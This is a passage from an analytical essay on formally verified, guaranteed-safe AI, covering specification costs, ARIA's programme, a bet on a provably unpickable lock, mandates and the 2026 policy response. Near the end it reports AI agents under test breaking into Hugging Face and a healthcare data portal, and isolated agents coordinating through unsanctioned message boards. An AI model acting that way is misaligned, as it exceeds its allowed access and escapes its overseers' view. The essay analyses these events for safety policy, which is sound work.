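In the middle row, making proofs another ten times cheaper would reduce the total only from 40.6 to 40.06. Making specification and modelling five times cheaper would reduce it to 8.6, a nearly 12-fold saving overall. So if Dickson is right about the shares, the disagreement is about how much AI can help with specification, and further progress in proving theorems will do little to settle it.

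Practitioners increasingly report that specification is the bottleneck. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), who write for a company that sells verification, say in *The proof is in the spec* that as proofs get cheaper, the difficulty moves to specification, modelling and the choice of assumptions. Succinct's engineers report in *An Experiment in Formal Verification with Claude* that writing the "trusted base", the part that people must take on trust, was harder than getting the proofs. These reports fit Dickson's view, but specification would also become the bottleneck if it had been cheap all along. In the top row of the table, specification rises from a tenth of the cost to more than nine tenths, while the total cost falls by a factor of nine.

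For ordinary software, the top row is probably closer to the truth. Kleppmann says writing a specification is vastly quicker than writing the proof by hand. Anthropic's project had an even easier start, because programmers had already written the fuzz tests, and "does not crash" means much the same thing for every library, which makes it easier to reuse than most requirements.

AI may help less with specifications than with proofs, because a checker catches bad proofs but not specifications that miss what people meant. In a random sample of successful solutions from the vericoding benchmark, Bursuc and colleagues found that about 9 per cent had specifications that were too weak, and another 15 per cent had specifications that AI had translated badly from another source. The proofs were valid, but roughly a quarter of them proved something other than what the task's designers had intended.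 Kleppmann expects AI to help translate between formal and ordinary language, and considers the risk of losing meaning in translation manageable. At this error rate, managing that risk depends on careful human review.

Cheap proofs can make the review easier. An attempt to prove something false usually gets stuck, often at a point that reveals a mistake. Succinct's engineers found this way that one of their cryptographic protocols had a slightly weaker privacy property than they had claimed. Tolmach and Klaus describe how the head of Claude Code at Anthropic had a model formalise one of the company's software kits and got 16 sets of bug fixes from a couple of short prompts. They call this an excellent way of finding bugs, but say that it does not yet answer the question "is this code correct?" Proof attempts do not reveal that a specification is too weak, because the proof still succeeds.

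Sometimes people can test a specification against the thing it describes. In Anthropic's project, Claude also wrote an interpreter for part of the programming language Python, with a proof that it follows a formal account of how Python behaves. To check that account, the researchers ran more than 1.7 million random programs on both the new interpreter and the standard one. The results agreed in 99.95 per cent of cases, and the remaining 850 or so were known edge cases. This is about the strongest evidence anyone can get for a specification, and it was possible because a working copy of Python already exists and takes very little computing to run.

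None of these projects measures the cost of proving how a general AI agent behaves in the physical world. They deal with programs, and their models describe processors and operating systems that people designed and documented. A gatekeeper for a biology laboratory would need a specification of harm and a model of living cells, which researchers can't check against real cells 1.7 million times in an afternoon. I expect its costs to be closer to the bottom row of the table, but the 80 units there are a guess, and the software projects provide no measurement to replace it.

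## Timing and adoption: forecasts, a bet, a public programme, a survey and policy

Cheap software proofs make AI safer only if they arrive in time and people use them. They may arrive too late, because the AI that could do the modelling, specifying and proving may be the same AI that people needed to verify first.

### Will help arrive before the danger?

Let $t_h$ be the date when AI becomes good enough to help build safety guarantees, and $t_d$ the date when AI becomes dangerous enough to need them. Let $L$ be the time it takes to build and install the guarantees with that help. The plan works only if

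$$t_h + L < t_d.$$

In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Dickson argues that for modelling and specification, $t_h$ comes too late. An AGI, on the usual definition, is about as capable as a human expert. Human experts have already spent millions of hours on physics, biological modelling and brain scanning, and they are still far from the models that a safety proof would need. Dickson therefore doubts that even several orders of magnitude more expert-level workers would make a decisive difference soon, and concludes that only superintelligence could. This seems to dismiss the extra workers too quickly, because a thousand times as many experts would be an enormous change for any science, although each experiment on living cells would still take just as long.

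Tegmark and Omohundro concede that their own plan faces a version of the dilemma, since an AI that can explain itself in code may already have to be an AGI. Their alternative is to have a second AI do mechanistic interpretability on the first, so the first doesn't need to understand itself. But the second AI would have to be very good at understanding networks, and so far the demonstrations are small.

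Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* puts $t_h$ much earlier. Ammann has in mind AI that works like a coding assistant, drafting part of a formal model, suggesting edits, and looking for cases the model gets wrong that would surprise the human expert. People still write and audit the model, because an AI that did the whole job could introduce its own mistakes or deceptions. Ammann also limits the guarantees to AI that could greatly help a malicious group or copy itself out of a laboratory, but could not discover and exploit new laws of physics by thought alone.

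The software proofs of 2026 support Ammann's view on proving, since AI systems well short of superintelligence wrote them. No comparable evidence exists yet for models of biology or human behaviour, which were the main subject of Dickson's argument.

Even if Ammann is right about $t_h$, $L$ may be long. A commenter on the 2024 article by Goldhaber and Omohundro thought their programme would take at least a "5-10-year Manhattan project", even with powerful AI assistance. Omohundro replied that AIs would do most of the work. The remaining worries were getting programmers to change their habits and replacing existing infrastructure, especially physical infrastructure. Omohundro agreed that the human response was "the great unknown", but said programmers would only have to ask an AI for formal verification, not learn it themselves.

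Faster AI progress doesn't necessarily help. Suppose AI can provide useful help six years before it poses serious danger, and installing the guarantees takes five years. The plan succeeds with a year to spare. If AI develops twice as fast, the gap shrinks to three years, and the plan fails unless the installation time $L$ falls by at least two years. AI can speed up the proofs, but it may do little to speed up replacing chips or negotiating a treaty.

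### The 2024 forecasts

In July 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro reported that many researchers expected AI to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD in about two years. That forecast has held up. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science in 2026, with machine-checkable proofs.

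They also described a "potential positive scenario". In 2025, enthusiasts would adapt Llama 4, then the expected next version of Meta's freely downloadable model, to produce verified software and hardware. Organisations would give it their code and documentation and get back faster, provably secure replacements. The world's software vulnerabilities would "rapidly disappear", chipmakers would follow, and AI processors would eventually run only models with proven constraints.

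The ability to prove things arrived on schedule, but the mass replacement of software has not followed. In the autumn of 2026, Claude was still finding hundreds of bugs in widely used libraries. The scenario was a hopeful one, so it would be unfair to score it as a failed prediction. Omohundro had half expected this outcome, writing in the 2024 discussion that the big shifts probably wouldn't come until AI had caused disasters.

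### ARIA changes course

Hatfield-Dodds dismissed guaranteed safe AI as "vaporware" in a comment on Ammann's article and asked for a demonstration project. Another commenter thought the criticism was unfair so soon after the 2024 paper and said that the projects funded by ARIA and others should serve as tests.

ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme is the largest of these tests. It began in mid-2024 and runs until the end of 2027. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do economically valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and then to use that success to build a consensus that powerful AI should act only through gatekeepers.

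The programme had three branches: tools for modelling and proof, machine learning, and applications. In November 2025, shortly before applications closed, ARIA cancelled the second phase of the machine-learning branch, which would have paid a dedicated team to develop the AI abilities that the gatekeeper workflow needed. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that the last four or five leading models had all beaten expectations, and that many of these abilities would therefore probably appear soon without ARIA's money. Dalrymple had already thought it more likely than not that no applicant would be selected, and quickly agreed when a colleague suggested stopping immediately.

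ARIA moved the £18 million set aside for this work, about 30 per cent of the budget, to the tools. Ammann gives a second reason in the May 2026 version of *Safeguarded AI*: timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow "has become less likely". The new goal is societal resilience, which means making software, hardware and infrastructure harder for AI or its users to attack.

Cybersecurity comes first, and Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration in 2025 was a formally verified firewall for power grids, water systems and air traffic control, where internet connections have replaced dedicated wires. One precedent is HACMS, a programme run by DARPA, the American military's research agency. Its verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attacks by testers on real systems, one of them a manned helicopter.

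*From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes Keystone, one of the new projects, as an attempt to build verified software for running language models. Many customers' queries may share the same processor, so a flaw in this software could expose one customer's data to another or take the service down for everyone. A proof that the software keeps customers' data separate would be valuable, but it would not establish whether the model's answers are safe.

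Both sides can cite ARIA's change of course. Defenders can say that AI became useful for formal methods sooner than the programme's designers expected, as Ammann had argued against Dickson. The change also removes one cost, because nobody has to train a special model for the gatekeeper workflow if ordinary ones are good enough.

Critics can point out that a programme founded to build consensus around gatekeepers now considers that consensus less likely, and that its first applications are in software, where formal methods already worked best. Applications in energy, transport and medical devices are still planned, but for later. The programme set out to test whether anyone would adopt a gatekeeper, and now tests whether AI can make verified infrastructure cheap. That may be a better use of the money, but success would not show whether anyone would adopt a gatekeeper.

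Others who favour formal methods have moved in the same direction. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* (2025) calls proofs about the trained network itself "a nonstarter" and recommends hardening infrastructure instead. It treats verified software as one imperfect layer of defence among several.

### A bet on a lock

In 2024, Goldhaber and Omohundro proposed several projects, including a mechanical lock that is provably impossible to pick. Hatfield-Dodds called the lock "a beautifully compact crux for the overall approach" and offered to bet that nobody would try to build it, or that the attempt would fail. Omohundro declined, explaining that the projects were things that should happen, not predictions. Goldhaber accepted, staking $1,000 against Hatfield-Dodds's $10,000.

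Hatfield-Dodds wins the bet at the end of 2026 unless someone has produced a lock design with a formal proof that it can't be mechanically picked, and has manufactured at least three matching copies. If the locks exist, experts have until the end of 2027 to pick one. Goldhaber wins if they make credible attempts and fail. The design must be public beforehand and allow at least a thousand different keys. If nobody seriously tries to pick the lock, the bet is void and each side gives half its stake to charity.

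A lock is a good test because it is simple for a physical object but still has an adversary. Omohundro suggests separating the part that senses the key's shape from the part that checks whether the shape is right. In ordinary locks, one mechanism does both, and lockpickers exploit the feedback. The proof would still need a definition of picking, which is an example of the specification problem. A commenter asked whether using a key-shaped device with pressure sensors and electronically adjustable cuts would count as picking.

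Goldhaber later put the chance of winning below 10 per cent. Ignoring the void outcomes, these stakes break even at

$$\frac{1{,}000}{1{,}000 + 10{,}000} \approx 9\%,$$

so the bet had gone from attractive to roughly fair at best. The reason was that no relevant project combining physical and digital security had started in the previous six months. Goldhaber did not concede, being unsure how far AI alone might speed things up.

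If no lock appears by the deadline, Hatfield-Dodds will win the bet, but the result will reflect how much effort people made as much as whether the lock is feasible. The lack of an attempt doesn't show that the proof is impossible, but it does show that even a small, cheap and well-publicised demonstration failed to attract a team quickly, which is discouraging for a plan that involves redesigning the world's hardware.

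### Can anyone mandate the hardware?

The 2023 plan would make its hardware standard compulsory, so it wouldn't rely on voluntary adoption. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that this legal requirement would also create the missing investment, just as companies pay for clinical trials because they need approval from the FDA, the American drug regulator.

The comparison works better within a country than between countries. An unapproved drug sold abroad does little harm to patients at home, but an unproven AI running abroad can attack computers anywhere. The FDA can protect Americans without the consent of other governments, while a hardware mandate needs something close to a worldwide agreement, and no one has shown how to reach one.

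Goldhaber and Omohundro reject a pause in AI development for much the same reason. If the United States stopped, they write, China or another country could gain by speeding up, and anyone can share a powerful model online. A mandate faces the same temptation. A country will be inclined to keep to an agreement if

$$c < p \times s,$$

where $c$ is what it gives up by complying, $p$ is the chance that others would detect a breach, and $s$ is what it would then lose.

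Under a pause, $c$ includes all the gains from further progress, whereas under a mandate it is only the amount by which provable systems lag behind unverified ones. If the lag is small, a mandate is much easier to sustain than a pause, but if provable systems can't do most of what people want from AI, $c$ is nearly as large under a mandate as under a pause. A mandate is therefore more stable than a pause only to the extent that the competitiveness objection is wrong.

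Hardware enforcement could make breaches harder to commit and easier to detect, which helps with $p$. But governments could use the same control over chips and factories to enforce a pause, so this advantage is not specific to proof. A pause also doesn't have to be permanent to be useful. Omohundro signed the 2023 letter calling for one, and said in the discussion that extra time would be valuable if people used it to develop provable safety.

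A strict mandate may also block the training that the first step of the 2023 plan depends on. Training a neural network involves running it many times before anyone could have a proof about it, which may be impossible if powerful chips run only proven code. An exemption for sealed laboratories could solve this, provided somebody can prove that nothing harmful gets out.

*Highly Secure Inference Data Centers*, from the American research institute RAND, describes a design for a sealed facility that would protect trained models against the most capable states. It uses formally verified protocols between its compartments and one-way data links, and it requires limited connectivity and fixed software. Those restrictions might be acceptable for a few sensitive uses, but they would seriously handicap an assistant that has to browse the web and learn new tools.

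Without a mandate, companies face the same temptation as countries, because a developer that waited years for strong evidence of safety would fall behind rivals that did not. A careful developer may decide that continuing to compete is the responsible choice, because its models could help limit the damage done by less careful developers. Sincere concern about safety is therefore not enough to make a company wait for a proof. This matters a great deal if powerful AI is only a few years away, since the evidence would have to cover both deception by the model and theft by a determined state.

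Ammann offers two reasons why guarantees might spread anyway. The first is that world models and specifications can be reused, which shares the cost of building them across many systems and weakens the incentive to evade the guarantees. But this doesn't compensate users for work that the gatekeeper won't allow.

The second is that rivals can check a proof without trusting each other. A government might prove that a data centre's training run stayed within an agreed computing limit, using cryptography that reveals nothing else about the run. Test results are harder to share, because the other side may want to see the model and the tests, which are commercially and strategically sensitive.

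Dickson objects that the actual machine may differ from the one the proof describes. It could have a hidden back door or a manufacturing defect, so the proof would have to come with continuous physical inspection. Ammann answers that cryptographic authentication can tie a proof to a particular system, but agrees that people must then be able to trust the hardware. So proofs can make an agreement easier to police once trusted hardware is in place, but they are less help in getting rivals to install it.

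### Do disasters create demand for proof?

Goldhaber and Omohundro argued that societies tend to act after harm, so an AI attack that brought down a power grid or the financial system would create a "huge demand for AI-secure infrastructure". They advised preparing for that moment, and cited a prediction market that gave a 29 per cent chance of an AI "warning shot" before 20 October 2026.

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* says that hundreds of supposedly isolated agents had coordinated through unsanctioned message boards. It also mentions an OpenAI agent that got into the data portal of Australia's public healthcare system. Tech Policy Press reports that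 Hugging Face had already stopped the break-in by the time OpenAI realised, five days later, that its own test was responsible.

In the political response that followed, leading AI companies signed voluntary commitments with the White House that call for safety teams and outside auditors. Both examine how a company manages risk, and neither requires a mathematical proof. US Executive Order 14409 uses a classified benchmark of hacking ability to determine which models it covers. A benchmark is a test, and supporters of proof consider tests inadequate evidence.

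This is only a partial test of the forecast, because the 2026 incidents did not cut off power or close banks. A much worse attack might produce a much stronger demand. But the incidents did lead to action, and governments and companies first turned to kinds of oversight that already existed in other industries. A company can buy an audit within weeks, while verified software for running AI models was still a research project and ARIA's tools were not due to be finished until the end of 2027.

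Specialists are more interested. Tech Policy Press uses the break-in to argue that verification has to catch up with AI in engineering, biotechnology and defence. In August, Idaho National Laboratory's *Grounded Reasoning and Artificial Intelligence for National Security (GRAINS) Workshop Breakout Questions* (2026) asked experts how formal methods could set guaranteed limits on AI in national security and critical infrastructure. The workshop came weeks after the break-in, so its organisers may well have planned it beforehand. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), an agenda for the whole field of AI security, ranks formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. It predicts that AI will make such proofs practical for many parts of the infrastructure, but says they cannot remove every risk.
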